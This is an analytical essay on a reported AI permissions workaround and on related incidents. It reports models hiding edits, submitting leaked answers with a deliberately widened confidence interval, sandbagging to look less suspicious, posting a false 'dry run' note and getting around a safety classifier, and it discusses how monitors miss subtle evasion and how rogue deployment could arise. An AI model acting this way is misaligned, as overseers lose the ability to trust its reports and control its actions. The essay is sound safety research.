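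The card's shorter description may be of the same episode. If so, the model also took steps to keep its changes out of the version history. Tidying would explain removing a few helper lines, but not hiding the edits themselves, which were presumably the purpose of the task. An innocent explanation is still possible, because programmers sometimes keep a local change out of a shared history, but concealment is clearly the better explanation if the two descriptions match. If they don't, tidying and concealment are fairly close in plausibility, given the model's published words and actions.

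The last row of the table adapts Ward and colleagues' test so that Anthropic could run it. Anthropic could restart the session many times from just before the clean-up, with a user who has said that they know about the workaround and don't mind. If the model had made the code disable itself to hide the workaround, it would now have less reason to do so, whereas if it had been tidying up, it would do the same as before.

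### A clearer case and a weaker one

The model's aim is much easier to see in the estimation problem, the other cover-up that Anthropic analysed in detail. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran too broad a search, apparently by accident, and the answer appeared in the results. The model did not mention this. According to Anthropic, it submitted the leaked number as its own estimate and widened the confidence interval, the range within which it said the true value probably lay. It wrote in its visible reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

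For the task, widening the range only made the answer less informative. The model would have had no reason to do it if nobody could have become suspicious, so the case easily meets Ward and colleagues' test. It also comes close to a lie in the traditional sense, because a confidence interval expresses how uncertain the estimator is, and the model reported uncertainty it did not have so that the reader would believe it was uncertain.

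In Anthropic's shorter account of this case, the model instead tried to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer. That would be slightly less brazen than submitting the leaked number, but it shows the same concern with appearances. Anthropic also reports that, in a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately chose a worse one to look less suspicious.

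In another session, an early version of the model had been told not to change anything, but it needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on a website. It tried to post one, with a message attached saying that this was a dry run and nothing would really be posted. When the system refused the action, the model said it had been an accident. Unlike the comment in the permissions episode, the dry-run message was false whatever the model's motive.

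The blocked-flag case is much weaker evidence of concealment. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a risky permission setting into a script, and the model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then left the setting out but let the user supply it when starting the program, and added a comment telling them to do so. The classifier blocked that version too, so the model wrote a script without the workaround.

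The model was trying to get past a check, but it left a comment telling the user plainly what was missing and how to add it. Whether this was concealment depends on who was supposed to be kept from knowing. The user would have learned everything, and the classifier could read the comment too. It is also often right for an agent to leave a decision to the user, who may have authority that the agent lacks. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate.

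Anthropic seems undecided about whether this case was concealment. Near the start of the card, it lists what is very probably the same event among violations that the model tried to conceal, and says the model obfuscated the request. Later, it analyzes the case under overly aggressive actions rather than in the section on cover-ups. The later classification fits the details better.

The permissions episode falls between the two cases. As in the estimation problem, the model changed what a later reader would find. But in the estimation problem it wrote that it was worried about looking suspicious, while in the permissions episode it gave a reason that an honest programmer might also have given.

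### Why monitoring found only unsubtle attempts

Anthropic writes that the bypass attempts its routine monitoring detected "never attempted to be subtle", but code that disables itself to keep a file comparison clean seems subtle. Either such attempts are very rare, or monitoring tends to miss them.

Part of the conflict may arise because Anthropic lists clearly dishonest behaviour separately from bypass attempts, so subtle attempts may have ended up under another heading. Anthropic is more careful in its risk update, where it describes this kind of behaviour as usually overt and adds that the model very rarely lied about its actions or tried to make them harder to notice.

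A monitor can also make subtle attempts look rarer than they are. Suppose one bypass attempt in ten is subtle, and monitoring catches 90% of overt attempts but only 10% of subtle ones. Subtle attempts would then make up about 1% of those detected (0.01 ÷ 0.82). An analyst who read fifty detected cases would probably see none, and might conclude the model never makes subtle attempts.

Anthropic's own tests give some idea of what its monitoring misses. The monitor in use when staff first had Mythos Preview flagged 70% of 69 test runs in which the model had completed a secret side task set by testers. Its replacement flagged 93%. The older monitor also caught six of seven internal transcripts that Anthropic had selected for reckless behaviour or security risk, while the newer one caught five. The whole system also found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means.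 However, Anthropic warns that its follow-up investigations may not reliably catch subtler misbehaviour when the evidence is ambiguous.

These limits probably matter less for the permissions episode than they seem to, because the monitor reads transcripts and the model stated its plan openly in the transcript. Such monitoring should be fairly good at finding agents that hide things from their users, but much worse at finding agents that also hide them from the transcript. Mythos Preview had little ability to hide things from the transcript. In one set of tests, it completed a secret task while reasoning at length without being detected by the monitor about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models.

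Rarity therefore better explains why few cases like the permissions episode have been found. The absence of cases where concealment extends to the transcript is weaker evidence that such concealment is rare, and it will weaken further as models get better at controlling what they write.

### METR's grading of incidents

METR scores each of the 44 incidents in its public catalogue for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the examples of lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing methods that are less likely to be detected.

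Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or an effort to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

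Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The permissions episode is very probably one of the 13 cases from the Mythos Preview card, because METR included every incident that public documents described in enough detail. METR gives the individual scores in an appendix to its risk report.

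A deception score can't settle whether the design was concealment. Within a tier, the score measures how hard the behaviour was to discover, and thorough tidying can make behaviour as hard to discover as deliberate hiding can. For this episode, the grader would also have relied on an account in which Anthropic had already called the behaviour a cover-up.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The permissions episode fits this pattern whether or not the self-deleting design was concealment, since the model was trying to edit some files and anything it hid was a by-product of that.

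### Reading intent into selected anecdotes

Some researchers would object to drawing any conclusion about aims from a case like this. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words, but they had not worked out how often an ape that made many signs would produce an apt pair by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

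Summerfield and colleagues find the same habits in work on scheming, including picking striking examples from large amounts of material, leaving out comparisons, and using words such as "pretending" that assume a mental state. They argue that an agent deceives only if it gives false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Researchers who can't establish both should be careful about calling a behavior deception.

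Anthropic selected the permissions episode from a very large number of sessions, and calling it a "cover-up" assumes an aim. Anthropic also has not published how often the model makes its helper code remove itself in jobs where it has every permission it needs, though it has the transcripts to find out. If the model does this in 80% of those jobs, the self-disabling design is barely evidence of concealment, but if it does so in only 2%, the design is much harder to explain as habit.

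The usual reply is that a single case is enough when the worry is about the worst a system might do. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would show which. This is a good answer for the permissions episode. It is weaker for the estimation problem, where the model wrote down why it was widening the range. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such reasoning is suggestive, but warn that it may reflect only part of what produced the model's answer.

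Summerfield and colleagues aimed their objection mainly at experiments, and it is also weaker against real use. Many of those experiments gave a model a goal, blocked the honest ways of reaching it and left a dishonest one open, but nobody is known to have arranged the permissions episode. Anthropic also published rates alongside its examples, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend, though it has not given the clear description of the circumstances that they also ask for. They make a similar complaint about a well-known story in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, deceived a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. A researcher had suggested using the worker, and without seeing the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much other help the model had.

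A more systematic approach is to collect many incidents and judge them all by the same rule. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) does this for real-world reports, using a classifier instructed to assume ordinary error when uncertain. An agent that deletes the wrong files, for example, may simply have misunderstood the request. The paper points out that error will become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models become more capable. This won't help much in judging self-disabling code, because the innocent explanation there is good programming practice rather than a mistake, and a more capable model is probably more likely to clean up after itself.

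## What the model's internal activity can tell us

Tidying and concealment explain the self-disabling code about equally well if we consider only the model's published words and actions. But Anthropic also examined the numbers the model computed internally while it planned the workaround and cleaned up. Those numbers are Anthropic's main evidence that the model meant to hide something, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the tools for reading them work.

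### How researchers find and name features

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. Researchers have had trouble interpreting these numbers one at a time. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so each number helps represent many concepts.

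A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the concepts. An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input by way of an internal code. Here the input is an activation *h*, and the network rebuilds it as a sum of fixed directions:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* is a strength of zero or more, and *b* is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

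‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. The trained network can rebuild most activations fairly well from a few directions. Each direction is a *feature*, and it "fires" at a token when its strength there is high. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

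Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards directions that people can understand. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the passages where it fires most strongly and writing down what they have in common. To test the label, researchers use it to predict where the feature will fire in new text. The OpenAI researchers who first automated this procedure warned that a label can pass the test by describing something that only correlates with what the feature does. The label "strategic manipulation" is therefore a summary of a set of passages, and it may be inaccurate.

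### Verbalizers and steering

An *activation verbalizer* produces free text instead of labels. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Mythos Preview to summarize the meaning of the activation at a single token. A month after the card, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) described the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

A *natural language autoencoder* is an autoencoder that encodes a model's activations as English text. Its two parts, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, are both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short descriptions. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those descriptions alone. Without initial training, the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on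 summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

The finished pairs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is a perfect copy. The reward does not depend on whether the text is true or readable. Some early runs without the preparatory stage began producing gibberish while their reconstructions improved.

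*Steering* tests what an internal pattern does. Researchers add or subtract a direction in the model's activations while it runs and watch how its behaviour changes. In a closely related experiment, which Šekrst and Geld use as their standard of good evidence, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature they had labelled "Texas" fired before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

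### What Anthropic found in the session

While the model composed its plan, features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware activated. The verbalizer's output became excited in tone ("This is getting interesting!") and included the phrase "consistent malicious code-generation style".

A feature for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model wrote the line that set off the inserted code. During the clean-up, features for strategic manipulation fired, and the verbalizer produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the verbalizer described parts of the exploit as deliberately innocuous-looking. If that description is accurate, the model disguised the exploit as well as removing it, though Anthropic quotes nothing as explicit from the model's own text.

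In its summary of the three cover-ups, Anthropic concludes that the early versions were "aware their actions were deceptive", even where their visible text left this unclear. This follows only if the features' labels are right, the features reflect what the model was doing rather than what the text was about, and representing a concept such as concealment amounts to knowing that one is doing wrong.

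### Whether the labels are right

The labels for backdoors and malware are easy to accept, because the model was writing code that resembled both. The "strategic manipulation" label is more doubtful. Anthropic shows a feature with the same label firing in a training run while the model searched its files for the grading criteria. The model may have been preparing to cheat, but it was not yet manipulating anyone. If this is the same feature, it probably responds to something broader, such as looking for an advantage the model was not supposed to have.

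In another training run, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered emptying them. Anthropic calls the result a valid solution and suggests that the model represented ignoring an implied restriction as morally wrong. That is possible, but the label may also be overdramatic. Either way, features with dark names can fire during fairly harmless workarounds.

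### The model's own act or the subject of the text

A malware feature may also activate when a model reads a news story about malware or writes dialogue for a fictional hacker. When Anthropic monitored training, it grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. It does not describe a similar check for the permissions episode. Code that gains rights through a settings file looks like attack code regardless of who writes it, and writing it for a security course would presumably activate the same features. The features active during the planning stage are therefore weak evidence of awareness.

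Activations from the clean-up are better evidence, because a comment about keeping file comparisons clean does not mention manipulation. But activations also carry information from earlier text, which in this session included a plan the model had called "sneaky".

The estimation problem, in which the model accidentally saw the answer, allows a better comparison. When the model wrote the search that was too broad, no worrying features fired. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for holding privileged information fired strongly, and features for avoiding suspicion fired as the model widened its confidence interval. The subject was the same throughout, so the change probably reflects the model's new situation. Anthropic reports no such comparison for the permissions episode, although the session must have included some innocent work before the model ran into the missing permission.

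The same problem affects the verbalizer, perhaps more seriously. It is a full language model, so it can add conclusions that are not in the activation. A programmer who read only the transcript might well describe the last step as a clean-up to avoid detection. The verbalizer could have produced the same description from traces of the text in the activation.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how far such guessing could account for the results of two earlier verbalization methods. They compared each method's answers to factual questions with those of the same model reading only the original text. On average, reading the text alone matched the better method for one model (64% correct each) and beat it for another (68% against 61%). A good score on such questions therefore does not show that a verbalizer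 extracts anything beyond what is in the text.

Natural language autoencoders are newer, but about 95% of the text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for training resembled ordinary pretraining text, in which the model is reading rather than acting. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem with tools that answer questions about activations. Many of them learn by predicting how ordinary text continues, which requires knowing the preceding words but little about what the model is thinking. Training on a model's own reasoning instead improved the tools only slightly.

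### Representing a wrong and knowing that one does it

In the blocked-flag case, the model tried to get past a safety classifier by leaving a risky setting for the user to add. Anthropic found that features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as the model wrote this workaround, although the text mentioned none of these. But the verbalizer's output included "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

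This is very probably one of the three cases for which the card's summary claims awareness of deception, but Anthropic's detailed reading of the case contradicts that claim. That reading also means that secrecy features can fire when a model regards its action as proper, so their firing in the permissions episode cannot establish that the model knew it was doing wrong.

The verbalizer's output does distinguish the two cases. In the permissions episode it included "malicious" and "avoid detection", and nothing Anthropic quotes suggests the model thought its action was legitimate. So the evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong comes mostly from the verbalizer, the less reliable of the two tools.

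In its detailed analysis of aggressive actions, Anthropic claims more modestly that features often indicate "some degree of awareness" that an action is unsafe or breaks a rule. The evidence supports this claim much better. A model can represent an action as breaking a rule and still treat the breach as a technicality.

### What steering implies about cause

Even a correctly labelled feature may not have caused the action it accompanies. Anthropic tested this on a different session, in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When researchers strongly amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched for credentials less often, because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead of refusing.

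In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, but stronger amplification led the model to refuse. Anthropic suggests that such a feature represents both the act and a negative judgement of it, so a weak signal may only make the model consider the act, while a strong one may add enough disapproval to prevent it.

A feature that fires during an action may be encouraging it or holding it back. Brake lights, for example, come on just before many collisions because the driver is trying to avoid them. The concealment feature might have fired because an aim to conceal was driving the model's behavior, or because it was part of a process that opposed the action but was too weak to stop it. Anthropic reports no steering experiment on the permissions episode, so outsiders can't tell which.

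The steering result is some evidence that the model "knew". If the feature represents disapproval, disapproval was present to some degree whenever the feature fired. But the researchers produced the refusals by pushing the feature well above its usual level, so those refusals may be weak evidence of its effect at the strength it reached on its own.

In other steering experiments, pushing the model towards calm, positive emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while pushing it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The excited phrases from the planning stage loosely fit this pattern, though a verbalizer's phrases don't measure emotion.

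### How much one feature should change one's mind

Even odds between tidying and concealment are a reasonable starting point. Suppose that a concealment feature fires in 90% of deceptive clean-ups and in 30% of innocent ones. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If it fires, the probability that the clean-up was deceptive is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75%.

That is a real increase, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that the model was tidying. The result also depends heavily on how often the feature fires during innocent clean-ups. If it fired in 80% of them, the probability would rise only to about 53%. Anthropic has not published this rate. When monitoring training, it flagged transcripts in which a feature fired more strongly than in 99% of a comparison set, but a general comparison set probably contains very few clean-ups of privileged code.

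The calculation also assumes that researchers chose the feature before looking. Suppose instead that they examine ten suspicious-sounding features and report whichever ones fire. If each fires independently in 30% of innocent clean-ups, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. In a deceptive case, the chance is almost 100%. Learning that "a suspicious feature fired" then raises the probability of deception from 50% to about 51%.

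Real features overlap, so ten of them would not give ten independent chances of a false alarm, and several that fire together are not independent pieces of evidence. It would help to know which features did not fire. In the example, about nine of the ten would fire in a deceptive clean-up and about three in an innocent one, so the complete list would be far more informative than any selection from it.

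Anthropic took some precautions against choosing features afterwards. For monitoring, it began with a fixed list of concepts, including deception, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find the matching features. But it then added notable features that its researchers had come across in individual transcripts, and it does not say which of the features in the permissions episode came from the original list.

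The verbalizer gives researchers even more to choose from, because it writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation and a session contains thousands of activations. As a safeguard, Anthropic looks for themes that recur across several tokens. The quoted phrases from the clean-up share a theme, which makes it less likely that "cleanup to avoid detection" was a stray phrase.

### How faithful verbalizers are

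Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the verbalizer's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. "To avoid detection" is closer to a theme than a detail, which is mildly encouraging. However, these figures cover only claims that researchers could check against the text, which excludes claims about the model's purpose.

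Šekrst and Geld argue that the training can't guarantee such claims even in principle. The reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activation, but the description doesn't have to explain correctly what the activation does. Given "cleanup to avoid detection", the reconstructor might rely mostly on the word "cleanup". The rest of the phrase assigns a motive, and a description that gave a false motive in similar words could score nearly as well.

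Researchers can partly check the verbalizer's text by steering the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Opus 4.6 for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers earned a penalty, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Researchers could similarly change "to avoid detection" to "to keep the comparison clean" and see whether the model still wrote code that disabled itself.

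*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions. Its experimenters trained a verbalizer for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting from deliberately false descriptions. It ended up capturing 68% of the variation, against 70% for one with a normal start, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with the normal start, only 7.6% of claims were plausible by the end, so this verbalizer was much worse than Anthropic's and the result may not carry over to large models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies another weakness: a verbalizer and its reconstructor can develop a code that works only between them.

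*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports the most relevant independent test. Monitors were given several short accounts of a conversation, one true and the others with one or two claims altered. A score of 0% means the evidence didn't help, and 100% means a perfect ranking. A language model judge scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another when it read the verbalizer's text, and 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. Monitors did much better at identifying which conversation the verbalizer's text came from.

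Tidying up and covering up are also similar explanations of the same event, the removal of some code after a workaround. A verbalizer could report the removal quite reliably but be poor at distinguishing between the two explanations.

Denamganaï also examined whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A simple statistical test on the activations could often detect this, but the verbalizer's text contained no mention of the hint. Bazzani and Mossing, working at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, found that extra training did not make verbalizers better at revealing a hint's influence. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

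However, verbalizers can reveal things that a model does not say. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. They recovered the word in most cases by verbalizing the difference between each model and its original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a verbalizer to an AI agent investigating a model with a hidden objective, and the agent could find the objective without seeing the training data. In both studies the researchers could check the results because they already knew the right answer, but nobody has a known answer to check against for the motive in the permissions episode.

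### Anthropic's later view of its tools

By autumn 2026, Anthropic was describing this general kind of evidence more cautiously than it had in April, when it inferred awareness of deception from it. In its assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders can confabulate, and treats their output as meaningful evidence when a second tool points to similar concepts. It puts the most trust in a model's visible reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For one incident, it writes only that the internal evidence "weakly suggested" a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

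Anthropic does not assume that what a model writes is true. In the same assessment, it regrets making strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. But the best published evidence about the model's motive in the permissions episode, by Anthropic's autumn ranking, is the word "sneaky" and a comment about clean file comparisons, and neither shows that the model meant to hide anything.

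Asking the model follow-up questions could add to the evidence from its internal activity. In the later investigation, researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question and recorded the model's reply. Anthropic has published no such replies for the permissions episode. Anyone who tried this would have to word the question in several ways, because the wording influenced the replies in the later investigation.

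## From one workaround to loss of control

Even if the model knew it was breaking a rule when it inserted its code, that would not show what it was trying to achieve. This matters to people who treat the permissions episode as a warning about *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing harm.

### Zeal, aims and independence

A hotel porter who can't find a blanket for a guest might force the lock on the linen cupboard. This is *zeal for the assigned task*, since he breaks a rule to do his job. Another porter might force the same lock because he steals from the hotel on every shift. He has an *independent aim*, which stays the same no matter who instructs him or what they ask for. Neither porter is capable of *uncontrolled operation*, because the manager can still take away their keys and send them home.

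The forced lock looks the same in both cases. To tell which porter did it, the manager would have to find out where the blankets went, and whether the porter also broke locks on nights when no guest had asked for anything. In an AI model, the signs of an independent aim would be unauthorised actions that don't help with the task, or that serve the same end across many unrelated tasks. To operate uncontrolled, the model would have to do much more, including obtaining computing power, running without anyone's permission and surviving attempts to shut it down.

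In the permissions episode, the model needed to edit some files and found a forbidden way to do it. We would expect this from a model overeager to finish its task, but a model with an independent aim might have done the same to appear useful. The episode alone therefore cannot rule out such an aim.

### Anthropic's case for zeal

Anthropic writes in the system card that it is "fairly confident" that incidents like this one were, at least loosely, attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means rather than to pursue an unrelated hidden goal. Most of the supporting argument is in the accompanying risk update.

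The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's monitoring of the model during reinforcement learning. Anthropic saw the model try to escalate its access after being blocked, but saw no clear case of a deceptive or very surprising action that was not roughly directed at the task. It also saw no sign of an unexpected *coherent goal*, one the model pursued consistently in different situations.

Anthropic also checked whether training might have taught the model to seek power. It looked for practice tasks that rewarded goals reaching far into the real world, or in which gaining resources or influence would improve the model's score. No task rated highly on these criteria, and staff read the highest-rated ones and found nothing concerning. However, a broader check had missed some tasks that rewarded cheating or other unwanted behaviour, so this one may also have missed tasks that rewarded seeking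 power.

Another argument comes from experience with older models. Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors were too poor at concealment to pursue a secret goal during heavy use without people noticing, and no such goal came to light. Mythos Preview was trained in a broadly similar way, so it probably has no secret goal either. Anthropic gives this argument less weight than it used to, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. In experiments where Anthropic tried to train misaligned models, small changes to the normal process did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. Anthropic has a similar reservation about these results, because the models involved were much less capable.

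Most of this evidence is that Anthropic looked for a hidden goal and did not find one, which is good evidence only if the model could not have hidden it. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide it had to avoid getting caught, and then behave well for months after its release. It considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview is more capable.

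The permissions episode is some evidence against a patient plan to gain power. A model with a long-term secret to protect would have been foolish to risk exposure over some file edits, and more foolish to call its plan "sneaky" in a transcript that other people could read. The inserted code also disabled itself, so the model gave up the extra rights once it had used them. This is the part of the episode that looks most like deception, but an agent that wanted power for later would have had good reason to leave the code in place.

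Less consistent kinds of misalignment are harder to rule out. A model might have no constant goal but still behave badly in particular situations, perhaps because of something it learned in pretraining. Anthropic calls this context-dependent misalignment and thinks the main danger would come from situations that both trigger the bad behaviour and offer a good opportunity for serious harm. It expects such situations to be rare.

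### Harm without a hidden aim

Even without a hidden aim, an agent can do great harm while trying only to finish its task. Verma and Tkeshelashvili make this point about the system card, citing the early version that was asked to end one evaluation job on a server and ended all of them. They treat this as an example of a control failure without strong evidence of a coherent hidden goal. Anthropic's definition of the risk is compatible with this point, since it covers misaligned actions that raise the chance of later harm even if the model did not intend that effect.

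Verma and Tkeshelashvili also object to Anthropic's comparison of the model with a mountaineering guide. They think most people will be more like passengers on an airliner, with AI as the engine and part of the aircraft, whereas a guide's clients choose the guide and can stay off the mountain. The criticism is fair, because the people put at risk by an overzealous agent are often not the people who gave it the task. In the permissions episode, whoever had restricted the files may never have spoken to the user.

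Their classification of the incidents is less convincing. They list the deletion of traces under deception and self-preserving behaviour, but deleting a few lines of inserted code does nothing to preserve the model. It may have hidden the workaround, which would be ordinary deception.

An overzealous agent can behave in ways that look like self-preservation on some tasks. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep a service running, and an administrator then decides to shut the service down. An agent that tries to get around every obstacle may try to get around the administrator too. It would be resisting human control with no aim except the one its user gave it. This is the instrumental convergence that OpenAI mentioned in connection with o1.

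The distinction between zeal and an independent aim still matters, mainly because it affects how people can fix the problem. A zealous agent normally has no reason to resist a user who changes or cancels the task. An agent with an independent aim would lose something whenever people corrected it, so it would have a reason to resist correction in every session and to hide its resistance. The damage either agent does depends more on its skill, its access and its task than on which kind of agent it is.

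### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's pilot assessment, published in May 2026, groups its evidence under three headings. *Means* covers the harmful actions that agents could take, *motive* covers whether they might attempt them, and *opportunity* covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

An agent can have a motive in this sense without having a goal of its own. In the permissions episode, a blocked task seems to have been enough of a motive. The model's programming skill was the means, and the badly protected configuration file was the opportunity. Serious harm requires all three, so a company can reduce the risk by limiting any one of them.

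METR used the scheme to assess the danger of a *rogue deployment*, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It drew on models and confidential information provided by the four participating companies, and on an exercise inside Anthropic in which testers looked for weaknesses.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. A small deployment might be a few agents using spare computing power until somebody noticed and switched them off. METR did not report that any agents had started one. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

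In the permissions episode, an agent gained rights that nobody had granted, which is one ability a rogue deployment would need. The episode was not itself a rogue deployment, because a user had started the agent and the inserted code was designed to stop working after it had run. It also provides no evidence of other abilities a rogue deployment would need, such as keeping agents running after a session ends or recovering from a shutdown.

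Anthropic's risk update considers two similar dangers. One is a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. The other is *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights to computers outside the company and runs there. Mythos Preview was not shown to be capable of self-exfiltration. It did not demonstrate access to its weights in the sandbox escape that a simulated user had asked for, and Anthropic mentions no such access in the permissions episode.

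Anthropic says it could not rely on Mythos Preview's limited access alone to rule out any of its six risk scenarios. According to the company, the model had no permission to manage access controls but did have the opportunity to attempt most of the actions in those scenarios. The permissions episode illustrates why a missing permission may not be enough, since the model got past one by changing a settings file.

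### Anthropic's four incidents

Events after April provide a test of Anthropic's reading. If zeal was the right explanation, more capable later models should sometimes have done more harm, but the harm should have come from attempts to finish assigned tasks. If the explanation was an independent aim, at least some harmful actions should have been unrelated to those tasks.

Anthropic published its assessment of the four cybersecurity incidents on 9 September. A configuration mistake had connected simulated capture-the-flag exercises to the real internet, although the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. The prompts did not say which systems were part of the exercise, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get. The incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

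The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems outside the exercise installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a similarly named real company, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

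Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. If it believed this, its actions look more like a terrible mistake than recklessness. To test this explanation, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

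Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. This suggests that working on the task had distorted the model's judgement. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It attributes the incidents to this fault and to recklessness, a willingness to continue with a task even when doing so could cause harm.

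The other models responded differently to the same kind of experiment. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic judged the incidents more severe than anything in its previous system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. It cited Mythos Preview's search for user credentials as one of the milder cases. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. This judgement is reasonable if one classifies misalignment by what the model was trying to do. But Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR's independent investigation was still to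 come.

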